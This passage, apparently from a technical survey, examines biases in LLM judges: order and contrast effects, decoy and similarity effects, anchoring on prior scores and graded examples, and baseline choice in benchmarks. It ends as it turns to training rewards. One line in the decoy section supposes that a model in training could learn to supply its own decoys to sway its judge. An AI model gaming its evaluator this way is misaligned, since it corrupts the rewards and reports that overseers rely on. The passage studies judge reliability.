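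Contrast could cause the same drift, because a borderline study looks better among irrelevant studies than among relevant ones. If Llama's decisions were tending toward a target share, information about the true share should have helped, but when Hida and colleagues added it to the batched prompt, none of Llama's 6,642 decisions changed. Gemini's verdicts on the proposals also fit a quota poorly, because a quota depends on the total number of acceptances so far and the verdicts depended only on the most recent one.

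The effect of the neighbours' order is further evidence against simple versions of both contrast and quota. A judge that compared each item with the batch average would be affected by which neighbours were present, but not by their order. Xie and Alanwar estimated that order accounted for 42% to 69% of the variation in a judge's underlying scores between random batches, while the choice of neighbours alone accounted for 11% to 22%. Reordering the other items changed 4% of verdicts on the first item in a batch, compared with about 10% to 12% of verdicts in other positions. The judge writes the first verdict before any other, so it can't depend on earlier ones.

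Xie and Alanwar also altered the verdicts and the texts separately. They stopped five small models just before each graded a target item, edited what came before and recorded the new grade. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 7% to 23% of the target decisions, and replacing only the neighbours' texts changed 9% to 26%. The experiments in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) put a previous judge's score in the prompt, whereas Xie and Alanwar edited verdicts that appeared to be the model's own.

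These percentages count changes in either direction, so they don't show whether a good neighbour lowers the target's grade. The edits also left some items with verdicts that didn't match their texts, which made the models less certain. That uncertainty could change a decision without any contrast or alternation. Shuffling the model's own earlier verdicts changed 5% to 19% of decisions, and the mismatches might explain this, but a quota can't, because the number of verdicts at each grade stayed the same.

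### Testing the explanations separately

A better experiment would vary the quality of the previous response and its verdict separately. Suppose a judge marks answers to the seasons question as pass or fail, and the target is the short response, which the judge passes about half the time. The target comes last, and each comparison changes either the text of the previous response or its verdict, keeping everything else before the target the same.

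| What changes before the target | Contrast with the previous text | Alternation | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| The previous response is full instead of padded, and both pass | Target passes less often | No change | No change |
| The same borderline response receives a pass instead of a fail | No change | Target passes less often | Target passes less often |
| Earlier verdicts change from fail to pass, but the last one stays the same | No change | No change, if only the last verdict matters | Target passes less often |

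The second and third comparisons should use responses that the judge passes about half of the time when it grades them alone, so that either verdict is plausible. This avoids the mismatches in Xie and Alanwar's edits. The researcher would write the chosen verdict into the judge's output and let the judge continue. Recording the probability of a pass, as Xie and Alanwar did, would also reveal shifts too small to change the verdict.

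In the second comparison, a judge may treat its own pass as evidence that the borderline response was good and then compare the target with that impression. This contrast effect would look like alternation. Only the first comparison clearly distinguishes the two, because a judge that merely switches verdicts should treat the full and padded responses the same when both pass.

A judge that alternates between verdicts may also be avoiding a repeated word rather than a repeated judgment. A tendency to avoid repeating "yes" would make the next response less likely to pass if the question is "Should this pass?" but more likely to pass if it is "Should this fail?" Temkit tried a reversal of this kind with two small models, but with only 21 items per model, the results were too uncertain to separate the explanations.

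Li and Ding's data would already allow a first test, because their random orders put each proposal after many different predecessors and their model estimates the quality of every proposal. Adding the previous proposal's quality to the formula, alongside its verdict, would show whether that quality has a separate effect. If a proposal does worse after an excellent accepted proposal than after a mediocre accepted one, alternation can't be the only cause. If only the previous verdict matters, contrast with the previous text becomes much less likely.

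## How weaker or similar rivals shift the choice

When a judge picks one winner from a list, *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) is the rule that a new response takes wins from each of the others in proportion. If a judge picks A twice as often as B, it should still do so after C joins the list. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, state the rule for a set of options S and a larger set S′ that contains it:

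P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | S′) / P(B | S′)

Here P(A | S) is the probability of choosing A from S. A weaker rule, *regularity*, says only that a new option can't make an old one more likely to win:

P(A | S′) ≤ P(A | S)

A judge that breaks regularity also breaks IIA, but it can break IIA without breaking regularity.

### Attraction, compromise and similarity

Suppose response A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, while response B scores 4 and 8. A judge that weights both criteria equally picks each response half the time. The table shows three responses that could be added to the comparison.

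| Added response | Accuracy | Clarity | How it compares | Effect it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 7 | 3 | Worse than A on both criteria, but more accurate than B | Attraction: A gains on B |
| E | 10 | 2 | More extreme than A, which is now in the middle | Compromise: A gains on B |
| A′ | 8 | 4 | A in other words | Similarity: A loses ground to B |

Suppose A and B each win 50% of the time before A′, a near-copy of A, is added. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), each of the three responses would then win a third of the time, so B would fall from 50% to 33%. If the judge instead treats A and A′ as one option, they split A's 50% and B keeps its share. This breaks IIA because it halves A's odds against B, but it satisfies regularity, which requires only that adding a response never raises another's share. An attraction effect can break both, for example if adding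 D, a weaker version of A, raises A's share from 50% to 60%.

Because D also resembles A, the similarity effect would lead D to take wins mainly from A, while the attraction effect would lead D to help A. An experiment that adds a weaker copy of one response therefore measures the net result of two opposing effects.

Attraction can arise when a judge gives each response a point for every rival it beats on each criterion. A and B start with one point each. When D joins, A has three points and B has two, because A beats D on both criteria and B beats it only on clarity. When E joins instead, all three responses have two points. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* makes the general point that adding up ranks can produce an attraction effect but not a compromise effect. A judge that adds up the scores themselves shows neither effect, because A and B still have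 12 each whichever response joins them.

### Decoys in human choices

In 1982, Huber, Payne and Puto compared people's choices between two consumer options with their choices when a third was added, a decoy that was worse than one of the two on every attribute. The decoy made people more likely to choose the option that beat it. This violates regularity, the rule that adding an option cannot make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Rath and colleagues note that five years earlier, the choice theorist Duncan Luce had observed that regularity was the only axiom of rational choice that no data had yet contradicted.

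Later studies often found a weaker effect, none at all or a reversal. Huber and colleagues replied in 2014 that a decoy may fail if people already strongly prefer one of the main options, can't easily see that the decoy is worse, differ in how they weigh the attributes, or strongly like or dislike the decoy. But Rath and colleagues report that a 2021 study using films avoided all these problems and still found an effect of exactly zero.

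Rath and colleagues propose that, in pairwise choices, the decoy must also clearly lose to the target (the option it is meant to help) but not to the competitor. Their star-shaped figures met this condition and produced an attraction effect. Rectangles met it only weakly, and in the same triangular layout they produced no effect on average. By this standard, D may not be a decoy for a judge that adds up scores, because its total of 10 is below A's and B's by the same margin.

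### Products and job candidates

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, adapted the 1982 design for language models. They described frying pans, phones, cars and properties by price and quality rating, listed the options in every order, and measured how much a decoy changed the target's share of choices. Adding the decoy raised GPT-4's choice of the target by 38 percentage points when the target was the more expensive product, but by only 5 points when it was the cheaper one.

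The other models showed no common pattern. Mistral's instruction-tuned model gained 24 points for more expensive targets and lost 3 for cheaper ones, while Flan-T5 lost 18 for more expensive targets and gained 20 for cheaper ones. The original GPT-3 lost 15 and 17 points respectively, but a position effect explains this. It nearly always chose the last option, and a model that always does this picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, a drop of 17 points.

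The evidence from hiring is more consistent. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between candidates for six jobs, where each job had two equally important qualifications. For a nursing job, one candidate had 3 years of experience in clinical decision-making and 6 in patient care, and another had 6 and 3. A third candidate, the decoy, had 2 and 5, worse than the first on both counts but better than the second in patient care.

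Averaged over all candidate orders, the decoy made the target more likely to win for all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and for five with GPT-4. The exception was GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer, where an effect appeared once the decoy had the same degree as the target. These increases violate regularity, the rule that adding an option can't make an existing one more likely to be chosen, as well as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Candidates who were worse than both rivals had little influence.

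Valkanova and Yordanov also found signs of a compromise effect, mainly in GPT-4. Adding a third candidate with 1 and 8 years of experience helped the candidate with 3 and 6, who then had the most balanced qualifications. When the added candidate was the most balanced, the target's chances fell markedly.

Warning the models about the effect did not reliably reduce the bias. The warning explained the effect, gave an example and advised the model how to avoid it, but the average bias did not change significantly in either model. For GPT-4, the bias shrank or reversed for house cleaners and social psychologists but grew slightly for other jobs. With only six jobs, the test could easily have missed a moderate average reduction. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning through the comparison would have helped.

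Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the effect by submitting a second, weaker CV. A model in training might similarly learn to supply its own decoys.

### Credibility ratings of medical articles

Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, tested people and nine language models on full articles about three COVID-19 treatments. In the decoy condition, a target article containing misinformation appeared with a more obviously false one. In the control condition, an unrelated article replaced the decoy. A decoy effect would raise the target's credibility rating on a five-point scale.

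GPT-4o rated the target 0.33 to 0.49 points higher beside the decoy on all three topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated it higher on two topics and lower on the third. These ratings came from prompts that included the model's earlier ratings from the same search session. When each set of articles had its own prompt, GPT-4o showed a clear increase on only one topic. GPT-3.5's ratings rose clearly on two topics with the session history but fell on all three without it.

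Across all sessions, people's ratings of the target did not clearly change on any topic. Liu and He conclude that the models were more susceptible to the decoy than people were, but the two groups had different tasks. The models received the text of every article, whereas people chose which search results to open and often never saw the decoy. The significance tests for the models also rest on 45 runs of each prompt, which are weak evidence of how the models would rate other articles.

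The experiment also doesn't isolate the attraction effect, because it measured one article's rating rather than a choice between two rivals. Contrast with the worse decoy could raise that rating even if the decoy raised every other article's rating equally. The decoy also replaced another article, so part of the difference could come from that article lowering the target's rating in the control condition.

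### Similar labels in a preregistered test

The most precise test of IIA uses very short options. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (October 2026), Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list instead of writing an answer. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made 299,463 calls.

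Jev had to choose the right label for a text, such as the purpose of a bank customer's message. For each text, the researchers identified the correct label A and its strongest wrong rival B, then added a third label C. They measured the change in log-odds:

ΔL = ln[P(A) / P(B)] with C − ln[P(A) / P(B)] without C

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires that adding a label leave the log odds between A and B unchanged (ΔL = 0). In the main analysis, which covered texts where both A and B had some support, every kind of added label shifted the log odds by more than chance would explain. The typical shift in the two main datasets was 0.20 to 0.52, after allowing for random variation between runs. A shift of 0.3 would move a probability of 70% to about 63% or 76%, depending on its direction. Even an unrelated label that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted the log odds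 by 0.20 to 0.23.

A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from it and moved the odds towards the correct label by 0.10 on average. This fits a similarity effect, because an attraction effect would have moved the odds towards the wrong answer. A label similar to the correct answer had no clear average effect when it came last.

Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer lowered the correct label's probability only from 65.6% to 64.0%, while IIA predicted a fall to about 49%. Jev therefore treated the paraphrase largely as a substitute for the original wrong answer. But the substitution was incomplete, since the paraphrase received about a third of the two wrong answers' combined probability instead of half.

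These shifts rarely changed the top choice. Across all the banking messages, it changed for 5% to 6% when the added label was not a paraphrase, and for 15% when it was. The effect on the odds grew as the list got longer, reaching about 1.0 with 255 options when the extra labels came from unrelated topics. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a later test of another model, also reports that the odds between the correct label and its rival changed with the number of options, but it did not control how similar the added options were.

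### Why a weak rival helps in one study and hurts in another

The hiring study and the Jev study added different kinds of options. The hiring decoy was worse than the target on both listed qualifications. The labels added in the Jev study were only similar to A or B, and labels have no separate attributes on which one could be worse than another. The two results don't contradict each other, and Rajput and colleagues leave tests with dominated options to future work.

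Ease of comparison probably also matters. Having 3 and 6 years of experience is clearly better than having 2 and 5. GPT-3.5 responded to the hiring decoy only when the decoy's pronoun matched the target's, even though gender was irrelevant, which suggests that the decoy works best when it is easy to match with the target. The models also differ, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are general chat models from 2023 and Jev is a specialized model from 2026. No study has tested the same model with both dominated and merely similar options.

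Full-text responses are less likely to produce a strong attraction effect than these job candidates. The judge has to work out for itself how accurate and clear each response is, and may not conclude that the decoy is worse than the target in every respect. The null result for films shows that the effect can disappear when the options are more natural. A judge that scores every response on several criteria before choosing might be more vulnerable, because its scores would form a table like the one in the hiring example.

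### Tests with complete responses

There is little direct evidence on AI judges. In an appendix to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank responses A, B and C to a prompt, then rank A, B and D. They counted how often replacing C with D reversed the order of A and B.

| Judge | Reversals when C or D came last | Reversals when C or D came first |
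|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

A and B kept the same order in the prompt, so swapping them can't explain the reversals. But Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often the order reversed when the judge saw the same three responses again, so some reversals may be random variation. They also didn't classify C and D as weaker, similar or more extreme, so their results can't separate the three effects. The higher rates when the changed response came first resemble a result in the Jev study, where similar labels and paraphrases shifted the odds more at the start of the list than at the end.

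In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of similarity. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and four AI judges chose the best answer from sets of two or three, with the positions balanced. Some sets contained answers from two closely related models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and one from an unrelated model. The comparison sets replaced one of the two related models' answers with an answer from another unrelated model of similar strength.

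IIA predicts that this replacement won't change the odds between the two answers that stay. Pooled over all prompts, having a close relative in the set raised the log-odds of the unrelated answer against the remaining relative by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), enough to turn an even contest into about 52.5% to 47.5%. The shift was in this direction, known as the similarity effect, for all four judges.

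When Bakshi and colleagues compared the odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03 and could have been due to chance. The shift remained clear for GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, at 0.12 each, but not for Claude Haiku 5.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Pooling prompts can create a similarity effect even when a judge obeys IIA on each one. Suppose A is three times as likely to win as B on one prompt and a third as likely on another, so they are even overall. If we add an equally strong copy of A, then A and its copy each win 3/7 of the time on the first prompt and B wins 1/7. On the second, A and its copy each win 1/5 of the time and B wins 3/5. The odds between A and B haven't changed on either prompt, but across both prompts B now wins 37% of the time and A only 31%. Bakshi and colleagues found that related models tended to do well on the same prompts, so this probably explains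 part of the pooled result.

Claude Haiku 5.5 showed one exception to the similarity pattern. When the related models were large and small versions from the same family, the larger one took wins from the unrelated model. This is consistent with an attraction effect, but the study did not establish that the smaller model's answers were worse on every criterion.

Evidence from people reading AI responses is also mixed. Bakshi and colleagues analysed ratings from 1,396 people who saw two to four answers on one screen. They found a clear similarity effect only for Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, whose answers were sometimes identical.

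Similarity can also matter when there are only two responses. In human votes on the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B 64.7% of the time, more than the 60.3% implied by their results against other models. One explanation is that similar answers differ in only a few details, which makes the better one easier to spot. The four AI judges also tended to choose more decisively between two versions of the same model, and this tendency was clear in three of them.

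Neither study of candidate responses tested a true decoy. The three answers to the seasons question could be used to test one, with the full response as the target, the short one as the competitor and the padded one as the decoy. The judge would first compare them in pairs, to confirm that it almost always prefers the full response to the padded one but has no strong preference between the padded and short ones. It would then choose from all three, in every order and with repeated runs. A control set would replace the padded response with one that wins about as often but is neither similar to the full response nor worse than it on every criterion. If the odds of the judge choosing the full response over the short one are higher with the padded response than with the control, the judge shows an attraction effect. If they are lower, the similarity effect is stronger.

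## Prior scores, scored examples and baseline responses as anchors

The anchor in a judge's prompt may be the score of an earlier draft, a graded example that shows how to use the scale, or a fixed response that every model's response is compared with. The prior score is most like the anchors that affect human judgment, because it can shift a verdict without telling the judge anything about the candidate. Examples and baselines give the judge information, so their effects are harder to classify.

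### A score from an earlier round

When a system revises a response until a judge accepts it, the last draft's score often stays in the prompt. For *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested whether such a score affects the next one. They had GPT-5.2 write one competent but unexceptional answer to each of 20 tasks in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. Eight judges scored these answers from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance, under three conditions:

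- No metadata: the judge saw only the task, the answer and the rubric.
- Revision: the prompt also labeled the answer as a revision.
- Prior score: the prompt added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a score between 0 and 3.99, as if an earlier judge had rejected the previous draft.

The researchers drew the prior scores at random and never changed the answers, so the scores carried no information about quality. The judges weren't told this. They scored each answer 100 times per condition at each of four temperatures, which produced 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the prior-score condition with the no-metadata condition.

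| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop in score was larger than chance would explain for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. The estimates are less precise than the number of scores suggests, because they rest on only 20 answers. Claude's 95% interval, for example, runs from −1.14 to −0.25. The drop also varied by type of task, averaging 0.05 points in code review and about 0.3 in each of the other three categories.

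An answer that would otherwise get a 5 can only lose points, which might explain some of the drops. But Kapetanovic and colleagues also looked at 60 combinations of judge and task where the usual score was between 3 and 4.5, leaving room to move either way. The score fell in 50 of them.

### Does the size of the number matter?

When GPT-4.1 judged one piece of creative writing, its average score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 when the prompt labeled the text a revision, and 4.36 when the prompt included a prior score. The probability that its score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100%, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this a threshold-like response, because the presence of the metadata mattered much more than the size of the number. In the wheel-of-fortune experiment, by contrast, people's estimates depended on which number they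 saw.

This pattern isn't general. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of it on the same text, and two larger Llama models hardly reacted to the metadata. Even GPT-4.1 responded to the size of the prior score when it judged a summary, raising its own score by 0.27 points for each extra point in the prior score. If the relationship is linear, a prior score of 1.0 would lead to a score of about 3.4, and a prior score of 3.9 would lead to about 4.2, which is almost the same as its score without metadata. This shift toward the prior score is the assimilation that human anchoring would predict.

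The experiment can't isolate the effect of the number, because the prior-score condition also added an attempt number and changed the metadata layout. A judge may be stricter with an answer that seems to have failed before, whatever its earlier score. All the prior scores were below the pass mark, so the study doesn't show whether a high one would raise the verdict. A better control would use the same layout but replace the score with an irrelevant number, such as a document code.

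### Wrong labels in a compliance check

A second experiment gives clearer evidence that judgments shift towards the anchor. It used 441 samples from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns, each labelled by a human as compliant, drifting or prohibited. GPT-4.1 judged the samples again, with or without an earlier label in the prompt.

The company's original classifier had mislabeled 222 of the samples. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors without metadata and 23.0% when the prompt mentioned only a revision. It corrected only 11.3% when the prompt showed the wrong label.

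For each of the other 219 samples, which the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers randomly picked one of the two wrong labels and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and the share of its verdicts that matched the chosen wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. This 7.3-point rise accounts for almost all of the 7.8-point drop in accuracy. Confusion or suspicion caused by the metadata would not explain why the judge favored that label over the other wrong one.

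### Warnings and written reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt on GPT-4.1, using a single summary. One told the judge to analyse the answer against each criterion before scoring it, and the other told it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata.

The metadata lowered the score by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with written reasoning and 0.46 with the warning. The warning stopped the size of the prior score from affecting the judge's score, but the presence of the metadata still lowered it by about as much as with the ordinary prompt. The warning also made the judge more lenient, raising scores both with and without the metadata.

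The warning worked better in the compliance check. With it, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label appeared. With written reasoning, the wrong label lowered accuracy from 68.0% to 62.6%, which was not clearly different from the drop under the ordinary prompt. The numerical test used only one text, so it can't show that warnings generally fail for scores, but a warning that works on one task may not work on another.

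People don't always keep to an earlier score either. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) asked 108 researchers to review a fake paper. One group saw a frozen animation that made the results look weak, scored the paper, then learned of the supposed technical fault and could revise their scores. The other group saw the working animation from the start. The first group's initial scores were lower, but after revision the study found no detectable difference between the groups. The comparison with AI judges is loose because the reviewers knew their first score rested on an error, which gave them a reason to dismiss it that the AI judges didn't have.

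### Examples that show how to use the scale

Developers sometimes add a graded example on purpose, much as Fasold and colleagues showed handball coaches the best and worst performances before they rated anyone. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested graded examples on 1,753 questions from the benchmark RewardBench 2. The judge, GPT-5.4, saw one response at a time and scored it from 1 to 10. It got a question right only if it gave the best of four responses the highest score, with no tie.

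Without an example, the judge was right on 71.7% of the questions. Showing it a bad response from another question in the same category, with its score, raised this to 73.8%, and showing it a good one raised it to 72.4%. An example from a different category also gave 72.4%, so the judge may have learned about the scale in general rather than about the topic. These gains are small compared with each figure's margin of error, which is about 2 points.

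The benefit disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight scores per response. Accuracy was then 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a bad one. With only one score per response, a fifth of the questions had ended in a tie, and averaging removed most of those ties even without an example. The test also can't detect whether an example lowers the scores of all four responses equally, because the best one still wins, although such a drop would leave fewer responses above a fixed pass mark.

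In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) studied the scores attached to reference answers. They gave five judges a reference answer to the same question the candidate had answered, labeled with a score from 1 to 5. The answers worth 5 came from the benchmarks. For each lower score, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o took turns writing an answer to fit that level and checking it.

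When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give the candidate a similar score. A reference with a score of 5 had a different effect, changing 35% to 49% of the scores that judges gave without a reference, but the new scores were among those that agreed best with human ratings. A large shift in scores therefore does not by itself show that an anchor did harm.

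Li and colleagues changed both the reference's text and its assigned score, so their study can't show which one affected the judge's scores. Attaching different scores to the same text would separate the two effects. Full-mark references also contain correct information about the question, which may explain why they helped.

### Choosing and balancing the examples

Scored examples can themselves introduce bias. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) reports that Llama models scored interview answers too generously. Examples from only the top of the scale reinforced this, and examples from only the bottom left the models unable to recognize better answers. One low, one medium and one high example worked best, raising agreement with human scores on one question from 0.215 to 0.363, where 1 is perfect agreement. With four or more examples, the models' scores drifted towards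 the score of the last one. This drift is much more like human anchoring than the improvement from the balanced set is.

Pass-or-fail examples can have a lopsided effect. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference. They kept the answers the same and changed the four worked examples in the judge's prompt. The table shows the share of 200 answers that the judge accepted in each of two datasets.

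| Verdicts in the examples | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One yes, three no | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two yes, two no (two sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| Three yes, one no | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Examples with three acceptances made the judge far too lenient, but examples with three rejections didn't make it too strict. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept responses, so the positive examples added to that tendency while the negative ones only offset it. The evidence for this asymmetry is limited because they tested only one set of examples for each imbalance, and the set with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types.

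A judge can also accept answers at close to the human rate and still make many errors. With three rejections among the examples, the judge wrongly accepted 33 of the 200 NExT-QA answers and wrongly rejected 30, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the total.

### When a reference answer misleads

A reference is most useful when a question has one correct answer. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that it helped judges on such questions but hurt them on news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable. Showing the judge the original article increased the share of its complaints that pointed to real errors. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain, probably because the judge treated some harmless differences from the reference as mistakes.

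A judge that anchors on an irrelevant score in one task may give too little weight to a supplied reference in another. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the correct reference with a wrong one and asked judges to grade answers against it. Grading became much less reliable because the judges often ignored the reference and relied on their own knowledge. Common changes to the prompt didn't solve the problem.

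### One baseline for every model

Benchmarks often compare every model with one fixed baseline because testing all pairs is expensive. With 22 models there are 231 pairs, but only 21 include a given baseline. The baseline is often a strong model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro in Feng and colleagues' runs of Arena-Hard.

A baseline response works very differently from the wheel of fortune, because the judge is supposed to compare each response with it and it supplies no number that could skew the verdict. The problems come from using those comparisons to rank models whose responses were never compared directly.

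Such a ranking assumes that preferences are *transitive*, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A judge can break this rule even if each of its choices seems reasonable. Suppose it compares three models' responses on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever response wins on two of the three criteria:

- On accuracy, the order is A, B, C.
- On clarity, the order is B, C, A.
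- On brevity, the order is C, A, B.

A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity, so the preferences form a cycle. Suppose each preference holds 60% of the time across a benchmark. The table shows the win rates against each possible baseline, counting the baseline's own score as 50%.

| Baseline | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
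| A | 50% | 40% | 60% | C, A, B |
| B | 60% | 50% | 40% | A, B, C |
| C | 40% | 60% | 50% | B, C, A |

Each model comes first under one baseline and last under another, although the judge's preferences never change.

### How often judges are inconsistent across pairs

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 20 models on AlpacaEval, judging each pair in both orders. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences on individual instructions were non-transitive in 4% of cases for a trio of models far apart in ability and 8.5% for a trio of similar models. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% regardless of the gap in ability. Position effects caused some of this, since non-transitive preferences were more common where the order affected a verdict. But some of GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were non-transitive even when all three stayed the same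 after the order was swapped.

The overall win rates contained no cycles. Rankings can still depend on the baseline without one, because the size of a win may be inconsistent. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into scores, gives each model one strength and predicts that log-odds add up:

log-odds(A beats C) = log-odds(A beats B) + log-odds(B beats C)

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their head-to-head comparisons, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo thus ranks ahead of GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline, but ties with it when GPT-4o is the baseline.

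When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. This is a strict test, since two almost equal models that swap places both count as changing rank. Comparing all pairs of models improved agreement with human votes on Chatbot Arena by less than this instability might suggest. After correcting for response length, the correlations with those votes correspond to 17 of 190 pairs in the wrong order with AlpacaEval's usual baseline and 13 when every model faced every other.

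Newer judges may produce few true cycles. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found none when GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano and four small open models compared school texts and student essays. Brocai and Becker counted a preference as a tie if it flipped when the order was swapped. Most of the remaining non-transitivity came from trios in which A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This pattern needn't be an error, because two differences that are each too small for the judge to detect can add up to one that it can detect.

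A judge's rate of non-transitivity is also a poor measure of how well it ranks. Gemma 3 4B was non-transitive in more than a quarter of trios and GPT-5.4 nano in about a tenth, yet their rankings agreed with human ratings about equally well.

Cycles still occur in some tasks, however. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The treatment of ties may explain part of the difference, since a judge that must pick a winner in three close comparisons can create a cycle by chance.

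### Why a middling baseline works better

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, and compared each resulting ranking with one based on all 231 pairs of models. When DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model. Using it gave a ranking that ordered about 5 pairs differently from the full ranking. The worst baseline was the strongest model, OpenAI's o3, with about 21 pairs ordered differently. Llama 4 Maverick, a low-ranked model, was almost as bad, with about 20. The general pattern was the same with four other judges.

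Even with a perfect judge, a very strong baseline does little to distinguish between responses because almost all of them lose to it. For example, if a benchmark's baseline is an expert's answer to the seasons question, the full and padded responses may both lose, and the result won't show that the full response is better. A very weak baseline has the same problem because both responses would win.

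Suppose a share w of the models beat the baseline on a given prompt and the rest lose. The prompt separates two randomly chosen models only if one wins and the other loses, which has a probability of about

2w(1 − w)

This is 50% when half of the models beat the baseline, 18% when a tenth do, and zero when all or none do. The best baseline for a prompt is therefore one that half of the models beat.

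On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. The judge used a five-step scale, so it could still separate a narrow loss from a clear one, but with o3 as the baseline, it gave two models different verdicts only 45% of the time. The highest rate for any baseline was 61%, for o3-mini.

The difference affects how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose one model beats another on 55% of the prompts that separate them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting this advantage requires 617 such prompts. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with the most informative baseline and 1,370 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains.

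The evidence for middling baselines is weaker when rankings are compared with human preferences. The ranking based on o3 again agreed least, with a Kendall's τ of 0.32 against the Chatbot Arena ranking. But the all-pairs ranking reached only 0.50, and some single baselines scored higher, including Qwen3 32B at 0.58. Some of their advantage may be luck, since the all-pairs ranking uses far more comparisons. Even so, the gap between the best and worst baselines was at least as large as the gap between the best and worst of the five judges.

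Whether a baseline is middling depends on the models being compared. A baseline that ranks in the middle of all 22 models would lose to nearly every leading model, so a test of only leading models needs a stronger one. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a trial with as few as 10 prompts could identify the least informative baselines. With three models or fewer, there is no reason to use an outside baseline, because comparing every pair takes no more judgments.

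## What order and contrast effects do to training rewards

In reinforcement learning, a judge's verdicts determine which responses a model becomes more likely to produce. The formulas that convert verdicts into rewards remove some distortions completely and leave others in place. The calculations below illustrate this for position and contrast effects by applying the standard reward formulas to invented judges. They are not published results, and they assume that the model doesn't learn to exploit the comparison itself.

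### From verdicts to rewards

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. One way to reward it is to collect preference labels and train a reward model on them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, give the usual loss for a pair in which the judge preferred response a to response b:

loss = −log σ(rₐ − r_b)

Here rₐ and r_b are the reward model's scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises above the other's.

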